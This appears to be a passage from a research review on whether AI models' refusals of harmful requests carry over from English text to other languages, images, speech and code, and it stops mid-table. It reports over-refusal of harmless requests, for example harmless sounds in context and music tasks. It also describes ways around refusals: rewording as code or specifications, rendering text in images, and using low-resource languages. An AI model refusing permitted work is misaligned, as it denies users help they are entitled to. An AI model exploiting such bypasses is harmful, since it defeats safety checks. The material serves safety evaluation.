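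A harmful request written in an image usually caused more over-refusal than a harmful picture did, up to 59.9% in Qwen3-VL-2B. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on harmful words, including words the model reads in an image. They then traced text refusals to a small set of safety neurons.

Older models handled text in images less well. *Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) tested two sizes each of LLaVA 1.6 and VILA 1.5 on requests involving cyberattacks, medical harm and hate speech. It compared typed requests with versions that put some of the harmful words in an image. The models understood fewer of the split versions of both the harmful requests and the harmless control questions, so part of the difference between typed and split versions came from poor reading.

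Refusals fell even among requests that the models understood. The drop was clearest for medical requests, which the models had refused reliably as text. It was smaller for hate speech and one of the cyberattack sets, which the models seldom refused even as text, so the refusal rate could not fall much. Human reviewers found that the automatic conversion had left some of the harmful words in the text in a quarter of the prompts they checked, so the true drop may be larger than the measured one.

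### Speech

A recording can contain exactly the same words as a typed request, so speech allows a closer comparison with text than images do. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on explicit harmful requests from 20 categories in English and Chinese. They presented each request as text, as clear synthetic speech, and as varied speech that differed in accent, age, emotion and background noise. The table gives refusal rates in percent for five of the models, counting answers that redirect the user to safe help as refusals.

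| Model | English text | English clear speech | English varied speech | Chinese text | Chinese clear speech | Chinese varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 |

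In English, these models' refusal rates barely fell when harmful requests were spoken instead of written, and Gemini-3-Pro's rose by nearly 10 points. In Chinese, the largest drop was 4.4 points, for Gemini-3-Flash.

Equal refusal rates show that changing the modality doesn't always produce a gap as large as the one found for images. As with languages, they don't prove that safety training transferred.

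Neither text nor speech is consistently weaker when requests are worded to get past refusals. With such wording in English, Gemini-3-Flash refused 17.4% of typed requests and 47.7% of spoken ones, while Kimi-Audio refused 78.0% of typed requests and 63.3% of spoken ones. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), speech raised the average attack success rate by about ten percentage points for OpenAI's model, but Qwen2.5-Omni was more vulnerable to text.

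Smaller and older audio models lost more safety when requests were spoken. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-Audio-7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal on 1,400 harmful requests, all spoken in the same neutral American voice. They scored safety only where the answer showed that the model had understood the request, so misheard words should not explain the results. Safety scores were 31% lower in speech than in text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% lower for Phi-4. These are relative falls, so they are not comparable with the percentage points in the tables above.

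Qwen2-Audio refused 46% of the spoken requests it understood, and Phi-4 refused 50%. But most of the other answers were harmless. Only 11% of all Qwen2-Audio's answers to these requests and 10% of Phi-4's contained risky or harmful content. An automatic judge sorted the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 85% of a sample.

#### Accent and tone

Aloufi and colleagues then repeated requests in different accents and emotional tones. The harmfulness of Phi-4's answers differed most between African accents and English or American ones. For Qwen2-Audio, the largest difference was between Indian accents and American or Australian ones. Harmfulness also differed when the same words were spoken in a sad voice rather than an angry or happy one. They report the size of these differences but not a refusal rate for each accent, so it is hard to say how many more harmful answers a given speaker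 would receive.

Wang and colleagues found little difference between clear and varied speech, but they discarded any clip in which transcription software got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African-accented English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with at most 5.3% for any variety of Chinese. The filter makes each recording more likely to match the text, but it also excludes the speech that a model is most likely to mishear.

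Evidence on tone of voice alone is weak. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) links an emotional tone to weaker refusal-related activity inside Qwen2-Audio, but it describes the finding as exploratory, and one of its comparisons changed the speaker as well as the tone.

#### Secrets and information in the voice

Some safeguards carried over to speech much less well than the refusal of explicit harm. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format, check or save secrets such as passwords and account numbers, when the safe response was to withhold them. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed the secret for 23.9% of typed requests, 77.7% of requests in clear speech and 81.2% of those in varied speech. Gemini-3-Flash's rate rose from 68.5% in text to about 90% in speech. The open models disclosed most of the secrets in both channels, but slightly fewer in speech.

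A model can disclose a spoken secret even when it is able to recognize it. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Flash directly about clear English recordings, it identified 98.0% of the secrets, yet it disclosed 88.8% of them when asked to process the same recordings. A good refusal rate for spoken requests about weapons or fraud is therefore weak evidence that other safety behaviour has carried over.

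Speech also contains information that a transcript leaves out. In one set of tests, a child's voice asked a question that would be safe to answer for an adult, such as how to use a power drill. The model was supposed to identify the speaker as a child and suggest adult help. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time, and Gemini-3-Pro warned or declined in 39.5% of cases. When the same question arrived as text with a note that the speaker was a child, the safest of three text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time, though this was not an audio model's own score on text.

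All the audio models were told to consider who was speaking and what was happening in the background, so they would probably do worse in ordinary use. Gemini-3-Pro did better with slurred speech, responding appropriately to 76.1% of those requests. In another test, where other people could overhear a sensitive conversation, it warned the user or held back in 94.3% of cases. GPT-4o-Audio did so in 8.3%, although it detected the background voices 57.5% of the time when asked.

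For both speech and images, models usually still refuse when the input contains the harmful words themselves, either spoken in a recording or written in an image. They refuse less reliably when they have to infer the danger from a picture or a voice.

#### Over-refusal in speech

Background sound can also make a harmful-sounding sentence harmless. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combined such sentences with recordings of scenes that explain them, such as cooking, sports, games or an emergency response. Human reviewers judged 92.0% of the sampled sentences harmful on their own and 95.3% harmless with the background. Twelve audio models still refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of the combined recordings.

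Every model refused less often when it also received a written description of the background. The models seem to use context better when it comes as text than when the same context comes as sound, as they did with the child's voice. Telling the models to think through the whole scene before answering also helped, and cut GPT-Audio's over-refusal from 43% to 18%. So at least some models could detect the background but did not use it by default.

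Yang and colleagues found no consistent effect of emotion, speaking speed or the speaker's gender. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused slightly less often when the voice was neutral than when it was happy or fearful, and Qwen3-Omni did the reverse. AOR-Bench's rates show that over-refusal is common in speech. They don't show whether it is more common than in text, because the benchmark has no typed version of each complete scene.

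### Code

Code can be the form of a request, as when someone writes the burglary question as a comment in a program, or it can be what the user wants, as when someone asks in plain English for a program that steals passwords. Only the first case tests transfer between channels, because the second changes the request itself.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of test prompts, cites an unpublished test in which the same team gave 13 coding models matched requests for harmful information and harmful programs. The models refused nearly all the requests for information, but their refusal rates for programs were between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points lower, depending on the model. A user can make both kinds of request in plain English, so this is not a gap between input channels.

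Mixing requests for harmful information with requests for harmful programs can make refusal rates misleading. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the information requests and 45% of the program requests. Its overall refusal rate would be 85% on a test with four information requests for every program request, and 55% if the ratio were reversed. Some of the collections in the review label the two kinds of request, but others combine them without labels.

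*SpecCloak* (2026) comes closer to a test of input form. It compares 104 harmful programming tasks in plain language with the same tasks written as engineering specifications, and models refused the specifications less often. However, every task asks for harmful code, so the result may not apply to other kinds of harmful help. The answers that replaced refusals included fragments and degenerate text as well as code, so refusals fell by more than useful harmful answers rose, as in the Yoruba results.

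The most direct comparison of plain language and code as inputs is *CodeAttack*, which dates from 2024 and tested the GPT, Claude and Llama 2 models of the time. It found that safety training in natural language generalized poorly to code inputs, and less well the further an input was from ordinary language. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (2026) reports that researchers still lack dedicated benchmarks for harmful requests that a model refuses in plain text but answers when they are written as pseudocode, an informal way of writing out a program's steps.

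Better tests with code would be useful because code removes two explanations that complicate the results for other channels. It doesn't pass through a separate encoder or projector, and a model that programs well can usually understand it. If such a model refused harmful requests less often when they were written as code, that would be good evidence of mismatched generalization.

In a fair test, researchers would request the same harmful information in plain language and in code, then do the same for harmful programs. They would also need harmless requests in both forms to measure over-refusal.

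### Language and modality combined

Users can change both the language and the modality of a request, for example by photographing a page of Slovenian text. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested whether combining the two changes weakens refusal more than either change alone. They translated harmful English requests into six languages and gave them to three models, both as text and as plain images of the text. The table gives average refusal rates in percent over three samples of 140 requests.

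| Language | GPT-4.1-mini, text | GPT-4.1-mini, image | Llama 4 Scout, text | Llama 4 Scout, image | Qwen2-VL-72B, text | Qwen2-VL-72B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87 | 81 | 74 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Spanish | 84 | 73 | 85 | 79 | 90 | 88 |
| French | 80 | 68 | 82 | 76 | 87 | 82 |
| German | 79 | 61 | 79 | 82 | 84 | 80 |
| Czech | 81 | 67 | 80 | 61 | 86 | 62 |
| Slovenian | 79 | 54 | 73 | 53 | 75 | 52 |
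| Valencian | 83 | 51 | 85 | 77 | 82 | 70 |

Changing both the language and the channel lowered refusal by more than the sum of the two separate effects in all six languages and all three models, though for Spanish in Qwen2-VL the difference was only one point. In GPT-4.1-mini, changing from English to Slovenian text lowered the refusal rate by 8 points, and changing from English text to an English image lowered it by 6. These add up to 14 points, but changing from English text to a Slovenian image lowered the rate by 33.

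Llama 4 Scout refused harmful English requests 10 points more often as images than as text, but it refused Slovenian requests 20 points less often as images. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this weakness.

When GPT-4.1-mini refused a request as text but not as an image, it usually gave a harmful answer to the image. Its attack success rate rose from 2% for text to 21% for images in Slovenian, and from 1% to 32% in Valencian, but only from 1% to 5% in English. So the model must have read many of the Slovenian and Valencian images well enough to answer the requests in them.

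The combined effect of language and image can be larger than the sum of their separate effects without any special interaction between the two. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal of harm exceeds some threshold. Putting a request in Slovenian might weaken the signal slightly, and so might putting it in an image. Either change alone could leave most requests above the threshold, but both together could push many below it.

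Derner and Batistič spot-checked the translations but did not measure how translation errors affected the results. All seven languages use the Latin alphabet, so the results may differ for scripts that vision encoders read less reliably. The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. When requests became images, GPT-4.1-mini lost 18 points in German and 14 in Czech, while Qwen2-VL lost 4 in German and 24 in Czech.

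The speech results weakly support the same conclusion. In six of the seven models that Wang and colleagues could test with both text and speech, switching from text to varied speech had a worse effect on refusal in Chinese than in English. The difference was under 3 points in the open models, but 7 points in Gemini-3-Flash and 9 in Gemini-3-Pro. Chinese has abundant training data, so the combined effect of language and speech may be larger for languages with less, such as Yoruba or Somali.

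## What developers and surveys report about deployed models

Outside researchers can measure how often a commercial model refuses requests, but they rarely know what its developer trained it on. Developers know this, and they publish some of their safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These tests cover models that people use, and sometimes compare them with early versions that outsiders never see.

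### GPT-4o and spoken requests

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety training that reduced harm in GPT-4o's text answers "successfully carried over to audio output". The model uses one network to process text, images and audio.

To test whether GPT-4o's safety behavior in text carried over to speech, OpenAI converted its text safety prompts to audio with its own voice generator. GPT-4o answered aloud, and OpenAI scored a transcript of each answer with the classifier it already used for text. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech. It avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech, so it did not keep its safety score high by refusing more spoken requests in general. OpenAI gave no margins of error, and differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

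The result applies to clear recordings of requests originally written as text. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real conversations. In a separate test with 27 English voices from many countries, it found no difference in safety behaviour between voices. But it saw anecdotal evidence that echoes, background noise, poor recordings and interruptions made the model less safe.

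GPT-4o also had some refusal training in audio, so its refusals there may not all be the result of transfer. OpenAI trained it to refuse to identify people by their voices, and correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. OpenAI also trained it not to guess traits such as intelligence from a voice, and to hedge when asked about a speaker's accent. Accuracy on these questions rose from 60% to 84%.

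Text training could not fully cover these requests, because the sensitive information is in the voice. However, a model that learns to refuse some spoken requests may become more likely to refuse others. GPT-4o's refusal of a spoken question about burglary could therefore come from text training alone, or from text training combined with audio training on other topics. OpenAI's claim is still better evidence of transfer than an outside measurement would be, because OpenAI knew what was in the training data.

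The finished product also had a moderation classifier that checked transcripts of the conversation and blocked some harmful content. This protects users, but it applies a text filter to speech and doesn't show that the model itself would have refused.

Tests that convert text prompts to speech also miss over-refusal in tasks that exist only in audio. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that GPT-4o got almost nothing right on some audio tasks that other models did well. It often refused, for example when asked to classify music by genre. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted audio, which may have made it too cautious about music, but the test did not establish the cause.

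### Transfer and direct training

Equal refusal rates in a finished model do not show how much of its safety transferred. In an example with invented numbers, a model receives safety training in English and then in Korean.

| Stage | Harmful English requests refused | Harmful Korean requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 20% | 20% |
| After English safety training | 95% | 80% |
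| After additional Korean safety training | 95% | 95% |

English training raised the refusal rate by 75 points in English and 60 in Korean, so four-fifths of the improvement transferred. Korean training then added the remaining 15 points in Korean. In another model, English training might have no effect on Korean refusals, and Korean training alone might raise the Korean rate from 20% to 95%. Both finished models would refuse 95% of requests in both languages.

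A refusal gap doesn't prove that transfer failed, either. If the developer in the example had stopped after the English training, the model would have had a 15-point gap even though most of the improvement had carried over. To measure transfer, researchers need a model's refusal rates before and after safety training in one channel, and the model must have had no safety training in the other.

It is hard to guarantee that a model has had no safety training in Korean, because developers can include Korean refusals in its training data unintentionally. They may tune the model on conversations from real users, who write in many languages, and some of those conversations may contain refusals. They may also train it on answers from an older model that already refuses in Korean.

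### System cards from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of harmful requests across 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic measured the share of answers that did not help with the requested harm, which is the opposite of an attack success rate. A useless answer therefore counts as safe.

Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of these requests through Anthropic's programming interface and 99.53% on its consumer website, claude.ai. The website adds a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message), while the interface test had none. Over-refusal was 0% through the interface and 0.34% on the website.

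Anthropic gives only one combined figure for all seven languages, so a poor result in one of them might not show. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests and every failure was in the same language, the harmless rate in that language would be about 63% through the interface and 97% on the website. The languages could therefore differ much more through the interface than on the website, where a large gap would be possible only if the weakest language supplied a small share of the requests. The over-refusal rate of 0% applies to every language, because a higher rate in any of them would raise the average above zero.

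Which model looks safer can also depend on whether one compares average scores or scores in each model's worst language. In an earlier test of ten languages, which Yong and colleagues reanalysed in their survey of safety research, the original ChatGPT model had an average harmlessness score of 85.6 and Google's PaLM-2 had 82.2. But ChatGPT's lowest score in any language was 62.6, while PaLM-2's was 70.1.

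In these seven languages, the share of harmful responses was 5.33% through Anthropic's interface without the system prompt and 0.47% on its website with it. Much of the website's safety in these languages therefore depends on the system prompt. The interface figure is a better guide to transfer because it better reflects what the model learned in training. Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring. Outside testers usually cannot switch these safeguards off.

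Anthropic explains the model's failures by topic. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse through the interface than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, mostly on requests about illegal drugs. It often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. Anthropic graded such answers more strictly than the automatic judge in the government institutes' test. Anthropic gives no similar explanation by language, so readers cannot tell whether this kind of failure was more common in Hindi than in English.

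The seven languages also leave out Yoruba, Zulu and Somali, in which academic studies found some of the largest failures, so Anthropic's results do not rule out large gaps in low-resource languages. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate test of how often the model responded safely to disallowed requests that combined text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

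This test compares two models on the same kind of input. It doesn't compare image requests with typed versions of the same requests, so it cannot measure a refusal gap between images and text. It also scores only responses to harmful requests, so it would miss the kind of over-refusal that images caused in some open models.

The table summarises what the safety chapters of the three cards report about each channel.

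| Model | Languages | Images | Speech | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | No refusal rates by language | No new risks found, no refusal rates | 93% not unsafe, compared with 95% in text | Similar in text and speech |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | One combined rate for seven languages | Not reported separately | Not reported | One combined rate for seven languages |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not reported separately | Safety compared with the previous model | Not an input | Not reported by channel |

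The last row has no speech result because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists only text and images as inputs. Both 2026 models already have successors. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later.

Code appears in these cards mainly as something a user asks for. Anthropic, for example, tested whether Fable 5.1's underlying model would carry out malicious tasks as a coding agent, which does not test code as an input channel. The model refused at rates similar to those of other recent Claude models.

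Developers disclose some information about training data, but not in enough detail to study transfer. In a public summary for the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI states that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text in many languages, including source code, and on more than a billion images. These totals do not show which of the channels contained examples of refusal.

Gaps are also hard to track from one model to the next because both companies revise their tests and graders between releases. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. If a company reruns older models on the new test but reports only the average, readers can compare overall scores but cannot see a change in one language.

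### How much safety research covers other languages

Academic research could fill some of these gaps, but most of it uses English. Yong and colleagues surveyed conference and workshop papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", and recorded each paper's topic and languages. When a paper did not name its languages, they checked the datasets it used.

The survey excluded 28% of the nearly 300 papers because they were not about the safety of language models. The yearly counts for the rest add up to 169 papers on English alone and 49 on other languages or combinations of languages. To check the method, pairs of annotators labelled some of the same papers, and their average agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

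English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. This ratio understates the difference in depth, because most papers on English covered no other language, while Chinese, Arabic and Spanish appeared mainly in studies of several languages. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Researchers can detect a low refusal rate in a study that broad, but they have less room to check whether bad translation, poor comprehension or weak safety training caused it.

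Yong and colleagues describe the language gap as widening, and in absolute terms it grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the share of papers that covered languages other than English rose from 1 of 7 to 35 of 153, or 23%. The 2020 sample is too small to establish a trend, though the counts do not suggest that English was becoming proportionally more dominant.

The search method may have made the gap look smaller or larger than it is. Yong and colleagues chose computational linguistics venues because they expected more linguistic diversity there than at the large machine learning conferences, so a wider search might have found an even larger share of English. But the search would also have missed a study of hate speech in Swahili if its abstract used neither search word. The survey ends in 2024, before most of the multilingual studies in the previous sections appeared, and it did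 not count papers by modality.

The imbalance was greatest in research on alignment and on attacks that bypass refusals, the two topics most relevant to transfer. Methods that work in English may therefore have been tested little in other languages, many of which have no reliable estimate of refusal rates. A language may have no published failures only because nobody has looked for them.

Yong and colleagues also checked what developers reported about the top models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Of the 24 models with a technical report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 had reports describing both safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. The other developers may have done this work without publishing it.

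## Experiments that train safety in one channel and test it in another

Some researchers avoid the uncertainty about what finished models were trained on by doing the safety training themselves in one channel and testing the model in another. Because they choose the training examples, they can exclude the test channel. If a model refuses more harmful Czech requests after training only on English refusals, the English training caused the change.

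An experiment that starts from a released chat model measures only what further English training adds. To measure more, some researchers start from a base model, which has had pretraining but no safety training, or first remove a chat model's refusals.

### Toxic text in 17 languages

An early positive result came from toxic text, such as insults and threats, rather than from refusals. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning that needs no separate scoring model. For a prompt *x*, a preferred continuation *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻, DPO minimises

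−log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))]).

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the frozen starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. Training makes the preferred continuation more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the starting model.

Li and colleagues then gave the models about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages. The models wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt, and an automatic classifier scored them for toxicity. The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages.

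| Model | Before English training | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues updated less than 2% of their trainable weights, but every weight in the two smallest models. The training also made the continuations less fluent by an automatic measure and, in the larger models, less varied. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed in the four languages the researchers checked.

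#### Shared toxic neurons

To find out why English training worked in other languages, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Each layer of the model contains a block of neurons whose combined output is

MLP(*x*) = Σⱼ *f*(*k*ⱼ·*x*) *v*ⱼ.

The key vector *k*ⱼ determines which inputs activate neuron *j*, *f* converts the match into an activation, and the neuron then adds the value vector *v*ⱼ to the model's internal state. Some value vectors make particular words more likely to come next.

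Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on English comments to find a direction that represents toxicity in mGPT, and picked out the 100 value vectors closest to it. The model has 196,608 neurons, and only 36 of the 100 that correspond to these vectors were active when it continued the English test prompts. Several of the 36 each promoted related words in many languages, such as sexual terms in English, Russian and Italian. Toxic prompts in other languages activated the same neurons.

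Manually reducing the activations of these 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. English DPO also reduced their activations in every language. This is good causal evidence that English training lowered toxicity in other languages by suppressing neurons the model also uses for those languages, although the detailed analysis covered only mGPT.

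#### Predicting the effect with sentence retrieval

The effect was stronger in some languages than in others, and Li and colleagues found that they could predict the differences from a measure called retrieval accuracy. They took 200 toxic prompts in English and their translations into, say, Spanish, and recorded how mGPT represented each sentence. For each Spanish sentence, they searched the English sentences for the one with the matching representation. Retrieval accuracy is the share of sentences for which this search finds the correct translation, averaged over the model's layers. It is high when the model represents a sentence similarly in both languages.

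Retrieval accuracy correlated with the percentage fall in toxicity at *r* = 0.73, so it accounted for just over half of the variation between languages. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the highest accuracy and the largest falls. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls.

A developer could use this test to identify languages at risk before doing any safety training, because it needs only translated sentences. The test does not show that similar representations cause transfer, because the four languages with the smallest falls also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining, and most of the languages with the largest falls are close relatives of English. With only 17 languages, it is hard to separate these factors. The experiment also left out low-resource languages, where transfer is most doubtful, because the toxicity classifier did not support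 them.

### Refusals in low-resource languages

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) had found much weaker transfer a few months earlier, in *The Language Barrier*. They trained the base version of Llama 2 (7B) on a public dataset of harmless answers, which they machine-translated into other languages. They tested the model in five high-resource languages, including English and Chinese, and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

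Fine-tuning in a single high-resource language reduced harmful answers only in the high-resource languages. Fine-tuning in a single low-resource language did not reduce them in either high-resource or low-resource languages. The model did not improve even in the language of its training examples, so this second result is more than a failure of transfer.

Training in all ten languages at once did not close the gap either. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful answers from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 66.0% in the high-resource languages and 78.0% in the low-resource ones. The scoring model that guided the reinforcement learning scored the better of two answers higher 63% of the time in high-resource languages and 49% in low-resource ones, the latter no better than chance.

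Shen and colleagues blame the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining. To test this, they fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 that had received extra pretraining in several languages. Its rate of harmful answers was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages. This is better evidence that multilingual pretraining helps in general than that it specifically fixes the problem in low-resource languages.

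The model also followed instructions poorly in every language. After supervised fine-tuning, only 38% of its answers in high-resource languages and 28% in low-resource ones were relevant to the request. The harmful rates above exclude irrelevant answers. Newer models have been trained on much more multilingual text, so their refusals may transfer across languages better than Llama 2's did.

### English refusals in 12 European languages

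Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a more controlled test with Llama 3.1. They started from versions in which other developers had removed the refusal direction, so the models answered most harmful requests. They then used DPO to restore refusals, with 2,889 training examples per language, each pairing a refusal with a harmful answer. The table gives average attack success rates in percent for different training languages. The low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

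| Training languages | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone is not enough. The 70B results support this. English training left an attack success rate of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages. But most of the safety gain did transfer. English examples alone cut the Slovenian rate by nearly three-quarters, from 73.3%, though the remaining rate was still too high for a developer to ignore. The 12-language set was also 12 times as large, so some of its advantage may come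 from the extra examples.

In the 8B model, English training seems to work better than training in all 12 languages. However, after English training, this model often answered in a different language from the question. The share of answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A safe refusal in English may be of little use to someone who asked in Slovak. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the question.

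Two features of the experiment may make transfer look easier than it is. Removing the refusal direction probably did not erase all of Meta's safety training, so English DPO may have partly restored old refusals in other languages. The training examples also only taught the models to refuse. General knowledge scores barely changed, but the main tests did not include harmless requests that sound harmful, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal.

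#### Transfer from each language to the others

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model in each language separately and tested it in all 12. The table shows attack success rates in percent for some combinations.

| Training language | Tested in English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 73.5 | 70.2 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 53.9 |
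| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 23.8 |
| Portuguese | 5.3 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 19.6 |
| Czech | 10.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 18.8 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 22.1 | 33.0 | 23.9 | 8.1 |

Safety training transferred much better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. English training cut the Latvian rate from 53.9% to 6.2%, while Latvian training cut the English rate only from 74.7% to 35.0%. Similarity between the two languages cannot alone explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The model did learn from the Latvian examples, which cut its Latvian rate to 8.1%.

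Krasnodębska and colleagues also report better transfer between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. The table only partly supports this. Training in English or French protected Portuguese better than training in Spanish or Portuguese did. Lithuanian is the closest relative of Latvian in the set, but training in Lithuanian left a Latvian rate of 13.8%, more than twice the rate after training in English. For this model, choosing a strong training language seems to have mattered more than choosing one related to the test language.

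### Why English training sometimes fails

Safety training on English data has transferred less well in other experiments. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on safety examples in English, or in both English and Italian. English training sometimes didn't improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Yet Italian is a high-resource language, and in the test by Krasnodębska and colleagues, English DPO cut the 8B model's Italian rate from 64.3% to 2.9%.

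Poor transfer cannot be the whole explanation, because training in both languages also did worse than other methods, including simple safety instructions in the prompt. Wu and Brandao used supervised fine-tuning, which, unlike DPO, does not show the model examples of answers to avoid. This may have made their training less effective in general.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, got very different results from the same English data in three models. They first looked for safety neurons, which in their study are small parts of the attention layers, where a model combines information from different words. They switched off one neuron at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. A neuron counted as a safety neuron in a given language if it was among the most influential 3% for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones.

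Some neurons passed this test both in English and in a weaker language. When Zhang and colleagues switched off these shared neurons in Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate in the weaker languages rose from 18.1% to 27.6%. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 18.4%. They then trained only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of each model's weights, on 802 harmful English requests paired with refusals. The full version of the method also used translations of these examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the test languages.

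| Model | Before | English examples only | English and translated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.8 | 42.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 7.2 | 0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the erratic results by saying that what the models learn from English stays confined to English. This does not fit Llama, whose rate fell by three-quarters, or Gemma, which became much less safe. If the training had affected only English, Gemma's safety in the other languages would not have changed, so the training must have damaged some of the safety that Gemma already had.

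The translated examples helped even when Zhang and colleagues trained randomly chosen neurons instead of safety neurons. Training these random neurons on the full set still cut Llama's rate from 30.2% to 5.2%. The choice of neurons mattered more on MultiJail, the set of human-translated requests from the 2023 GPT-4 tests, where the rate was 13.1% after training random neurons and 2.2% after training safety neurons. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) extends the idea from single neurons to pathways that run through several layers.

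#### Translating the reasoning

When models reason before they answer, developers can translate the request, the reasoning or both. Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language on about 1,000 safety examples with written reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of safe answers in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi on two sets of harmful requests.

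| Training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| English only | 66.0 | 75.4 |
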